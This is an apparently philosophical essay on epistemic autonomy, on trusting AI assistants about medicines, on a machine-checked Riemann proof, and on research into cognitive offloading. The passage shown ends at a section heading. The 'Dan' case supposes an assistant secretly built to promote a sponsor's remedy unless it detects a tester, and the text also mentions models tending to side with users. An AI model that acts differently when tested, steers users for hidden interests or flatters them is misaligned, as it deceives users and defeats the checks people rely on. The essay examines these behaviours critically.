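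Omar asks an AI assistant a question. His hospital has tested the assistant on questions about common medicines. He words his question neutrally and would ring a pharmacist if the answer looked odd.

Jean asks the assistant on her phone, as she does about everything. She has never wondered whether it is any good on medicines.

Dan took as much care as Omar did, and his assistant passed the same hospital's tests. But the assistant's maker has a secret deal with the company that sells the remedy, and built it to recommend that brand to anyone with a cold unless it detects that the person asking is a tester.

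By the standard of the self-sufficient knower, none of the four is autonomous, since even Ruth relies on measurements that other people published.

### Having reasons and deliberating

Sanford Goldberg offered a less demanding definition in a 2013 article, *Epistemic Dependence in Testimonial Belief, in the Classroom and Beyond*. An autonomous person "judges and decides for herself" based on reasons she has. She appreciates what those reasons show and could explain, if asked, how they bear on her decision. Ruth clearly meets this definition, but Jean does not, because she could say only that she always asks her phone.

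Whether Omar is epistemically autonomous depends on what counts as a reason. Matheson and Lougheed take Goldberg to mean direct reasons for thinking a claim true, such as facts about how the drugs act, and Omar has none. If reasons for trusting a source also count, he is autonomous, because he can explain why the hospital's tests matter. In 1972 Thomas Scanlon accepted reasons of this second kind. He allowed an autonomous person to rely on others' judgment if she could give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighed it against contrary evidence. Reductionists ask something similar of every hearer.

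The requirement to explain one's reasons may be too strict. An experienced nurse can sense that a dose is wrong before she can say why, and it would be odd to say she isn't thinking for herself. Young children are a different case. They believe much of what their teachers tell them, while a good education is also supposed to teach them to think for themselves. Goldberg doesn't see a contradiction here, and there need not be one if children who believe their teachers are gradually learning how to question them.

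In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) distinguishes first-order questions, such as whether Omar's two medicines are safe together, from higher-order questions, such as whom to trust about that. Omar defers on the first question and deliberates about the second. Ruth deliberates about the first, and Jean deliberates about neither. Matheson calls the opposite of deliberating "mere deference", which is believing something solely on another person's say-so. People who deliberate can still depend on others. Ruth can get her facts from journals and her training from teachers, as long as she evaluates the reasons herself.

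This describes Omar well, but makes it less obvious why anyone should want to be like Ruth. Matheson gives the example of Luna, who learns the molecular formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. Luna could try to work it out from measurements, but she would be far more likely than her friend to make a mistake. Matheson still argues that deliberating has epistemic value for a novice, whether or not it succeeds, partly because it can bring understanding. *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (Levy, 2023) reports another of Matheson's reasons, which concerns defeaters. Suppose Omar reads that the remedy can damage the liver. He can't tell whether the assistant took this into account, but Ruth can probably work out whether it matters.

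### Governing oneself through others

Zagzebski thinks that philosophers have confused autonomy with self-reliance. On her account, people govern their beliefs by reflecting conscientiously, trying to make them fit the world and one another. If this reflection leads someone to conclude that an authority is more likely than they are to get the truth, then governing themselves well requires them to believe the authority, and even to let its view preempt their own reasons. Omar is therefore as autonomous as Ruth. Ruth might be less autonomous than Omar if she did her own calculation despite good evidence that the hospital's assistant was better at it.

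Zagzebski would presumably say that Jean falls short of epistemic autonomy because she has never reflected on her source. But in a year's time Omar may look much like Jean, trusting the assistant as unquestioningly as Nguyen's climber trusts her rope. The difference may be that Omar's habit, unlike Jean's, began with a judgment that he can revise.

Levy agrees that good thinkers rely heavily on others, but objects to calling this autonomy. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and, when visitors object, explain that people who have it know when to listen respectfully, which is most of the time. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as misleading, since its defenders have to keep explaining that it includes deferring to people. He also thinks the name does harm. When people on social media urge others to "do your own research", critics usually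 mock them for not really having done any, instead of challenging the ideal itself.

Levy prefers "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly for the disposition to think with others and consult them. Battaly thinks people also need a separate virtue of autonomy. One of her examples is a woman who is confident that intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe, although nobody is in a position to know. Battaly says the woman thinks for herself too much. Levy replies that the woman could learn that nobody knows only by listening to experts in several sciences, so her mistake is that she doesn't listen to them enough.

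Omar does well by Levy's standard because he chooses and filters what he hears. So does Ruth, who builds on other people's work. Jean's case is less clear. Levy holds that people always think at least a little when they defer, and that even cult members consider whether their group's doctrines are plausible. If he is right, Jean does a little of what Omar does. But Levy expects people to look for signs such as competence, agreement among experts and shared values. These are hard to judge from an assistant's answer, so Jean may accept nearly everything the assistant says.

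"Interdependence" also leaves out choosing one's own questions, which "autonomy" captures. A person could consult others skilfully all her life about questions that somebody else had chosen for her. Levy himself still uses the word "autonomy". In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026), he and Carter argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. New Books Network's *Epistemic Ecology* describes a similar position in Catherine Elgin's 2025 book of the same name, in which people learn to correct themselves by their community's shared standards and also contribute to those standards.

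### Autonomy by degrees

Several of these verdicts would be easier to state if autonomy came in degrees. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) propose such an account in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*. They list four typical features of an autonomous believer, each of which a person can have more or less of: she figures things out herself, trusts others with good reason, forms beliefs without bypassing her own cognitive competences, and believes conscientiously.

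Their main example is the writing tool Grammarly. A nine-year-old called Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses it, while a professional editor, also called Agnes, retains high autonomy, presumably because she knows enough to reject a bad suggestion and the child does not. So whether an AI system reduces someone's autonomy depends partly on what they can already do and how well they understand such systems.

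On this account, Ruth scores highly on every feature and Jean scores poorly on most. Omar figures out less for himself than Ruth does, but he has good reason for his trust. One advantage of the account is that we do not have to choose between Ruth and Omar, though we would need some way of weighing the features to say which of them is more autonomous overall. A low score is not necessarily a criticism. The young Agnes may be learning to spell from the corrections, and could end up more autonomous than a child who was never corrected.

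Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. Levy cites psychologists' work on a similar effect outside AI, the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand things that they cannot explain when asked. Levy thinks this happens because we have access to other people's understanding and mistake it for our own. Ruth would be at risk if she had asked an assistant to do the chemistry, nodded along to each line, and later remembered the work as her own.

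### A source built to steer its user

Dan's case is harder for these accounts. He can give the same reasons for trusting his assistant as Omar can, so if reasons for trusting a source count, Goldberg's definition applies equally to both men. So does Matheson's distinction, since Dan also deliberated about whom to trust. On Zagzebski's account, Dan's trust will survive his reflection as long as the deal stays secret. Yet a commercial deal he doesn't know about determines which remedy he believes in. Matheson and Lougheed take from Joseph Raz the idea that autonomy rules out manipulation as well as coercion. If it does, Dan does not hold this belief autonomously, however carefully he thinks about it.

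Adam Carter has argued that even knowledge requires autonomy. Tweedt explains in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's 2022 book, that on Carter's view a belief counts as knowledge only if it came about through the person, without an external device compelling it. In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, Carter (2020) also warns that people who hand over parts of their thinking to technology give others radically new ways to manipulate it. But Dan asked a question, read the answer and believed it without being compelled, so a rule against compulsion alone would not cover his case.

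Dan's belief is unreliable, because the assistant would have recommended the brand even if it had been dangerous for him. That is a good reason to deny that his belief is justified, but unreliability isn't the only problem. Suppose a public health agency had secretly built the assistant and steered users only towards true beliefs, hiding any evidence that it thought might confuse them. Dan's beliefs would then be reliable, but he still wouldn't govern them.

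Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which roughly means controlling the evidence people receive in order to help them reach the truth. A judge practises it by keeping prejudicial evidence from a jury. Matheson and Lougheed think that such a juror loses some autonomy. She seems to lose much less than Dan, though, because the rules of evidence are public. She knows that somebody has filtered what she hears, and as a citizen she can argue for different rules. Dan can't object to the filtering or look elsewhere, because he doesn't know about it. So a person's autonomy seems to depend partly on whether others have hidden facts about a source that would have changed her mind about trusting it.

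### Understanding, critical thinking and independent opinions

Some philosophers make understanding a condition of autonomy. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, as Levy describes their view, hold that people who live by an intellectual tradition are autonomous only if they have made it their own by understanding it deeply. Levy objects that hardly anyone understands more than a few subjects this well. Someone who did understand a subject fully would also no longer need guidance in it, so the condition can't explain how to rely on others well. Omar has autonomy without understanding, because he chose his source with care but has no idea why the two drugs are compatible. Conversely, a student whose teachers have decided everything she reads may understand chemistry very well without ever having directed her own inquiries.

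On some accounts, autonomy also differs from critical thinking. For Tanesini, autonomy means having one's own reasons for a belief and being answerable for it, and an autonomous belief can still rest on poor evidence. A man who reads three forum posts and decides that a remedy cures flu has made up his own mind on poor evidence. Roberts and Wood would disagree, since they include good thinking in their definition of autonomy. Their definition makes the value of autonomy more obvious, but it leaves no simple way to describe the man with the forum posts. A skilled fact-checker who works only on claims her editor assigns thinks critically but lacks autonomy in choosing her questions.

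An autonomous person's opinions don't have to be independent of other people's either. If Omar and ten of his colleagues each choose the hospital's assistant carefully, they will all give the same answer about the remedy, and each will be autonomous on Zagzebski's account. But like the followers of Goldman's guru, they add no evidence for the answer by agreeing with it.

Independence is mainly valuable to groups. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 78% of the time:

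0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If two of them copy the third, the vote is right only 70% of the time. If all three copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the vote is right 90% of the time, and it would take nine independent voters to match that. So a group can gain accuracy by giving up its independence, but when the assistant is wrong, everyone is wrong and nobody is left to point it out. Levy concedes that people who see themselves as thinking with others might be too reluctant to disagree, but argues that institutions such as peer review can encourage useful dissent.

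### The abilities that autonomy requires

The accounts that allow people to rely on others define autonomy differently, but they call on much the same abilities:

- setting one's own questions, instead of taking up only those that somebody else supplies;
- assessing sources, including whether a source is good at this kind of question;
- noticing defeaters, such as a printed warning that contradicts the answer;
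- being able to withdraw trust from a source and find out in some other way.

Ruth and Omar have all of these. Jean may have some of them without using them, and it matters which. She still has some control over what she believes if she would stop using the assistant after reading that it was often wrong about medicines. But if she would keep asking it because she no longer knew how else to find out, she has lost the ability to withdraw her trust, even if nothing ever makes her notice. Dan could withdraw his trust if he learned about the deal, but the maker keeps it secret. This ability therefore depends on the source as well as the user.

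Not everyone would accept this list of abilities. Someone who thinks knowers should be self-sufficient would say that assessing sources is no substitute for doing without them. On a strict reading of Goldberg, the abilities are not enough, because Omar has them all but still lacks reasons that bear directly on the medicines. Matheson could accept them as a description of autonomy about whom to trust, but would add that Omar has not deliberated about the medicines themselves. On Tanesini's view, the list may require too much, because the man with the forum posts can answer for his belief even though he is bad at assessing sources.

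Zagzebski could accept all four abilities, but she would object if they meant that people must always assess a source before trusting it, because she thinks other people deserve some trust from the start. Levy would object to treating them as abilities that people have on their own. Jean could hardly discover by herself that her assistant is unreliable about medicines. Somebody would have to test it and publish the results where she would see them.

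## What users lose when they stop verifying

Jean, who asks the assistant on her phone about everything, is right about the cold remedy. Suppose her assistant is so good that she is right about nearly everything else too, and checking its answers would rarely reveal a mistake. Many people would still think she lacks something that Ruth, the retired chemist, has. Philosophers disagree about what Jean lacks and how valuable it is, and some of the likely losses affect other people more than her.

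### Knowing without understanding

Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows what caused the fire, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could do that, so he does not understand why the house burned down. Jean is in much the same position if her assistant tells her that the remedy is safe because the liver breaks down the two drugs in different ways.

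Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of why it is true, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She can also do this in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. If a doctor switched both women to a related medicine, Ruth could work out whether the remedy was still safe, but Jean would have to ask again. Hills thinks testimony is usually a poor way to acquire these abilities, because people can repeat an explanation without being able to use it.

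Jean might reply that she only wants to unblock her nose and doesn't need to learn pharmacology. That seems fair, but people sometimes want to see the reasons for themselves even when they could simply ask. Hazlett, in *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, imagines that a mathematician has secretly settled Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A raffle winner can either hear the answer from the mathematician or take a serum that lets her follow the proof herself. Hazlett expects many people to choose the serum, some of them even if following the proof took more time and effort. The same people would probably be happy just to be told when a train leaves, so the preference may be strongest where the reasons are interesting in themselves.

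Checking an answer is also different from understanding it. If Jean had read the leaflet in the box, she would have verified the answer, but a leaflet may say only that the combination is safe. By not checking, she loses understanding only if checking would have taken her through the reasons. Mathematicians now have an extreme example of a claim that people have checked thoroughly but do not understand.

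### A checked proof that nobody can explain

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge released no paper explaining it in ordinary language. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as about 60,000.

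Lean code that passes a computer's check may still prove something other than what its author says, so the check is not enough by itself. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is three or more. But the code lets a, b and c be zero, which makes the statement false. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

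Alpöge's proof passed these tests within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that this was the statement Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof-checking programs, some written by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the result.

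Mathematicians have better evidence for the Riemann hypothesis than for many theorems in their textbooks, but they cannot yet explain why it is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a prediction in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this defeats much of the purpose of a proof. Mathematicians value proofs because proofs give reasons for belief that do not rest on testimony. In practice they often take one another's word, but in principle any of them could check a proof alone. Benjamin Friedman makes a related point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". On this view, mathematicians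 learn by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they fail, and they can skip that attempt when the claim comes with a certificate.

Lean is an unusual authority because anyone can rerun the check, though that may take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company gave him access to one with 96 cores. "Empty triumph" also seems too harsh, because mathematicians had already proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding the new proof.

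### The medalists' declaration

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026), describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. If a machine can produce the solution without this process, the solution no longer shows that anyone has understood anything.

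Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and that neither group has the wrong temperament.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians have always used theorems they had not fully understood, and Nguyen thinks building on machine-checked proofs just gives them more to work with. Nguyen adds that nobody regrets using GPS without knowing how to determine longitude.

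Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything she relies on, but someone who uses an old theorem can usually find a person or a book that explains it, and someone who uses GPS can find an engineer. Nobody could yet find such an explanation for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That may change, since people have started to work through the proof with the help of AI.

### Whether an assistant can supply the understanding

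M. Levent Doğan, who also replied to the medalists, asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics. If assistants can explain as well as they can answer, people might get both beliefs and understanding from them.

In an early attempt to write a guide to the Riemann proof, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini and had a 265-page draft two days after the release. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full. This is a lot of progress for two days, but a reader who followed every page would still have to rely on the Lean code for the thirteen claims.

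Even a complete explanation might not give users the understanding they would gain by working something out themselves. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a constant row, and that the constant is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove the theorem, but when teachers later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. An assistant could have told him the rule in seconds, but he might have understood it less well.

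This is only one man's recollection of his childhood, and plenty of people have learned mathematics from good explanations. The abilities Hills describes suggest a way for users to test whether an explanation has worked. After Jean reads that the liver breaks down her two drugs in different ways, she could close the conversation and ask herself what would happen with a third drug that the liver breaks down in the same way as her medicine. If she can answer, she has understood something, although she still relies on the assistant for the facts about the liver. If those facts are wrong, she may mistakenly feel that she understands, so getting an explanation doesn't replace checking the facts.

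### Changing one's mind later

People also need the reasons for a belief after they have formed it, so that they know when to give it up. Suppose two years later Jean still believes the remedy is safe with her medicine, but her doctor has since doubled her dose, she has developed a kidney complaint, and the manufacturer has changed the remedy's ingredients. Any of these changes might make the combination dangerous. Ruth can tell which ones matter because she knows what her conclusion depended on. Jean never saw the reasons, so it may not occur to her that a kidney complaint has anything to do with a cold remedy. Matheson's argument about defeaters concerned facts that a person notices but cannot assess, whereas Jean may not notice that there is anything to assess.

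Jean could avoid much of this trouble by asking again each time she catches a cold, which takes a few seconds. She could also ask the assistant at the start what would change its answer, and note the reply. Ruth's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people rarely keep track of their reasons for a belief. He cited experiments in which participants received made-up feedback about their abilities and kept believing it after the experimenters told them it was made up. Ruth may well have forgotten her calculation by now, but she could redo it, and she is more likely than Jean to see that she should.

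Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that the environment AI helps to create can also make it harder to change one's mind. He adapts a case about Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She has since learned that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to stop believing it. Propagandists can use AI to target her with messages that support the belief. Algorithms can surround her with people who share it, even if nobody intends this. AI can also make statistics so easy to find that she sees a correlation between skin colour and success in her society and never looks into its causes. In each case, Claire is still free to change her mind, but keeping the belief takes less effort.

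Coeckelbergh does not measure how strong these effects are, and most of his examples concern social media and search engines. An assistant might make things easier for Claire, who could ask it privately why the correlation exists and get an answer her neighbours would never give her. There is some evidence that such conversations can change people's beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo became about 20% less confident in it on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory. An assistant that tends to agree with its user could have the opposite effect on someone who, unlike Claire, was happy with her beliefs.

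### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose three sisters want to know whether their father can take a cold remedy. One calls a pharmacist, one reads the leaflet, and one asks an AI assistant. If each source is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer will be right 97.2% of the time. If all three sisters instead ask the same assistant and get the same answer, they will be right only 90% of the time. They also lose the disagreement that could alert them to a mistake. With independent sources, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases but all three are wrong in only 0.1%, so one sister disagrees in 27 of every 28 cases where the majority is wrong.

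A better assistant could make up for the lost accuracy, but if it is wrong about this pair of medicines, it may be wrong for every family that asks about them. The company can at least correct the error for everyone at once, which nobody could do for a mistake that thousands of pharmacists had learned at college. But it has to find the error first, and it will do so sooner if some people are still checking.

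Economists call a similar problem an information cascade. In a model that Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published in 1992, people choose one after another, and each can see what the earlier people chose but not why. Suppose each person has private evidence that points to the right choice 70% of the time. If the first two people choose the same thing, the third should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have made the same choice whatever her evidence was, so he and everyone after him should also copy the first two, whatever their own evidence.

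If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. The first two are both right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. The probability that the crowd ends up copying the wrong choice is therefore:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

The chance that the copiers are wrong stays at 16% however many people join, whereas a majority of a thousand people who each followed their own evidence would almost never be wrong. Yet each person has good reason to copy, because it makes her right about 84% of the time instead of 70%. Someone who sticks to her own evidence is more likely to be wrong, but others can learn from her if they know she is doing so.

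Jean may notice that several neighbours take the remedy with the same prescription, and treat this as extra evidence for what her assistant told her, without realising that they all asked the same assistant. If the neighbours then recommend the combination online, another assistant may find their posts and repeat them. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such loops, between people and AI systems and among AI systems, narrow the range of ideas that both draw on and are already making views more alike.

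Users can catch an assistant's error even if few of them check. If an assistant gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about a pair of medicines, and 1% of users check, the probability that at least one of the first 300 checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the person who checks does all the work and others get most of the benefit, so people will tend to check less than would be best for everyone. The discovery also helps others only if the person who made it can tell them. A newspaper reader who finds a mistake can write to the editor, and other readers may see the correction, but a user who finds one in a private conversation may not report it to anyone.

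Hazlett gives a similar defense of the preference for seeing the reasons oneself. He argues that it benefits society by helping to make elections reliable and legitimate, even though it can look like selfishness or pride. Presumably, voters who all repeat one source add no more to an election than the sisters add to their vote.

Society can also leave checking to specialists, as it did when mathematicians tested the Riemann proof. Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so they ran several checkers written by different people in different languages, because one mistake was unlikely to affect them all. Rubinstein ran a further check with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof, but published the scripts so that anyone could repeat it. Few claims about medicines get this much scrutiny, and most answers from AI assistants get none.

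### Answering for one's beliefs

Suppose Jean tells a neighbour that the two medicines are safe together, and the neighbour becomes ill. Jean can explain that her phone told her so, but that is a weak excuse. Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) argue in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* that researchers who outsource work to AI enhancements are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may share that responsibility with the people who designed, marketed and sold the enhancement. If this also holds outside research, Jean is still responsible when she stops checking, but she can no longer meet that responsibility because she has no reasons to give when the neighbour asks for them.

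Coeckelbergh, on the other hand, doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs shaped by influences beyond their control. This doubt applies to Dan, who did everything one could ask of him, but whose assistant's maker had a secret deal with the company that sells the remedy. It applies less well to Jean, because nobody prevented her from reading the leaflet.

Moral beliefs make the problem harder. Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them herself, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd to ask a friend for directions. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she still lacks something important. A good person acts for the reasons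 that make an action right and can justify her actions to others, and Eleanor can't do either if all she has is her friend's word.

Others think Hills is too strict. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often do well to ask for moral advice, for instance when they suspect their own interests are distorting their judgment. Karen Jones describes a man, Peter, who is bad at recognising sexism and has good reason to rely on the women he lives with, who are better at it. It would be a mistake for him to trust his own judgment until he had learned to recognise sexism as they do.

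Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should move his mother into a care home against her wishes, and it says yes. He owes his mother an explanation, and telling her that an assistant recommended the move would be insulting. He also has less reason to defer than Peter, who can find out over time that his friends, having experienced sexism, notice things he misses. The man cannot similarly find out whether an assistant is good at moral questions, and he has no leaflet to compare its answer with. If he suspects that he wants the move for his own convenience, he should also worry that the assistant will side with him, since Cheng and colleagues found that models tend to side with users.

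He could still get a lot of help from the assistant without deferring to its verdict. It could tell him how often people his mother's age fall at home, what kinds of care she could get there, and what she might say against the move. He would want to check the facts, but he could weigh the considerations himself and then discuss them with her.

### The case for outsourcing

In a 2016 article, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued that there is nothing wrong in itself with "cognitive outsourcing", which means leaving others to gather and process information for us. If people inquire in order to have true beliefs, they should leave the work to whoever does it most reliably. On this view, the main risk for Jean is a bad source, and if she has one, she needs a better source rather than training in chemistry. This is persuasive about a cold remedy but less persuasive as a rule for everyone, because someone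 has to find out which sources are reliable, and people who care only about their own true beliefs may prefer to leave that to others as well.

Andy Clark's work suggests that Jean's phone may be part of her mind, in which case she isn't outsourcing anything. In a 1998 paper, he and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it counts as part of his mind. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and believes what he reads in it without hesitation. The same could be true of Jean and her phone.

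But Otto also wrote the notebook entries himself, after accepting that they were true. Jean's assistant tells her things she has never considered, and its maker can change it overnight, as if a stranger could rewrite Otto's notebook. Even if the assistant is part of her mind, a million other people would have the same part, so they would still share its errors.

In a 2025 article on generative AI, Clark cited research that found players of the board game Go made more original moves after programs had started to beat the best humans. This benefit is a reason to doubt that people who use AI must end up thinking less. But Go players still verify what they learn, because they find out whether a new move works by trying it against an opponent.

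Vallier, in *On the Noble Uses of AI*, accepts that people will lose some skills and argues that this can be worthwhile. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic but gave mathematicians time for harder problems. Vallier thinks people should hand over tedious work that takes no judgment and keep the ability to evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases. He compares two patients with the same diagnosis. One asks an AI which treatment to have and simply has it, with no way to notice a mistake. The other also saves work by using AI to find research reports, but she reads them and takes a list of questions to her doctor, so she could notice a mistake.

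The second patient has a serious illness, which is a good reason to spend several evenings reading. Few people would read that much about a cold remedy, and doing so would waste their time. Vallier's rule is also hard to apply to verification, which is often tedious but still takes judgment. Opening a link and finding the relevant sentence is dull, but a person who delegates it may never notice a warning in the next sentence.

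Vallier argues that people would use the time AI saves them well. He borrows a test from John Stuart Mill, who held that people who have experienced both intellectual and bodily pleasures prefer the intellectual ones. Vallier thinks that people who have moved beyond mechanical work likewise don't want to go back to it, although he admits that AI can also make them passive. But Mill's test depends on people who know both alternatives. A student who has always had an assistant to write her essays doesn't know what it is like to work out an argument, so she can't say whether she would prefer it.

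Vallier's own example of the danger is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had thousands of hours of experience between them, but they let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. Vallier blames skills that had faded through disuse. He also says that automation has made flying far safer overall, so the crash doesn't show that pilots should have refused it. Airlines can make their pilots practise emergencies in a simulator, but nobody makes Jean practise reading a leaflet, and as long as her assistant keeps giving her the right answers, nothing prompts her to find out whether she still can.

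## What experiments show about cognitive offloading

When Jean has a question about her medicines, she lets her phone work out the answer. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, who reviewed the research in 2016, define it as any physical action that reduces the mental work a task demands, such as tilting one's head to read a sideways label or setting a reminder. People don't worry much about reminders, but an AI assistant can also weigh evidence and reach a conclusion. Risko says in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

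Offloading could affect Jean in several ways that public discussion often confuses. Assisted performance is how well people do while they have the tool. Learning is what they gain from practising with the tool, compared with practising without it. Skill loss is a decline in a skill they already had.

Suppose a student can solve five out of ten fraction problems on her own and nine with an assistant. After a week of practising with the assistant, she can solve six on her own. Classmates who started at the same level and practised without help can solve seven. The assistant improved her performance while she used it, and she got better at fractions, but she learned less than she could have. Her mother, an accountant, used to solve all ten, but after years of leaving the arithmetic to software she solves eight. Only the mother has lost skill, and she might have declined with age anyway.

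To measure how a tool affects learning, researchers have to take it away and compare people who practised with it to people who practised without it. To measure skill loss, they also need to know how good people were beforehand, and they usually have to wait for the skill to fade, so an hour-long experiment can hardly detect skill loss even if it can show that people learned less.

### The Google effect

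The same worry arose about search engines. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more than those who believed it would save it. The review *Cognitive Debt* summarises the "Google effect" as a tendency to remember less information when we expect it to stay accessible, but to remember better where to find it.

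Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Another experiment in the 2011 paper suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of computers, but it failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remember saved information less well, but only if they have reason to think the computer saves it reliably. This is sensible behaviour, and it means that the effect is largely a choice about what to memorise, which need not weaken anyone's memory.

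Research on satellite navigation comes closer to measuring skill loss. Dahmani and Bohbot reported in 2020 that people who had used GPS more over their lives had somewhat worse spatial memory, with correlations of about −0.2. They retested some of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS most had declined most. *Cognitive Debt* concludes that GPS caused the decline, but only 13 people took the second test, and the study did not randomly assign GPS use.

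Gilbert doubts that AI will cause widespread skill loss. He tells Pillay that maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their capacity to do so. The distinction is useful, but it may not reassure someone who needs the skill at short notice, such as a driver whose phone dies in an unfamiliar city and who could learn the streets but doesn't yet know them.

### What surveys cannot establish

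Two widely cited surveys from 2025 seem to show that AI makes people think less. Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about times they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Gerlich studied 666 people and, according to *Cognitive Debt*, found correlations of −0.75 between cognitive offloading and critical thinking and 0.72 between AI use and offloading.

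Gerlich's correlations are very strong, but they fit several explanations. AI use might weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking might use AI more. Age or education could also affect both. Younger participants in Gerlich's study used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking, and more educated participants scored higher. A correlation can't show which explanation is right, however large the sample.

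Lee and colleagues' survey is also limited because it relies on workers' reports of their own thinking. A worker may report less effort because she has stopped thinking carefully, or because the AI did the dull part and left her with less to think about. People can also be badly wrong about how AI affects them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. A survey is useful for learning whether people feel they are thinking less, but it can't show what they could do without the assistant.

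### Experiments in which people learned less

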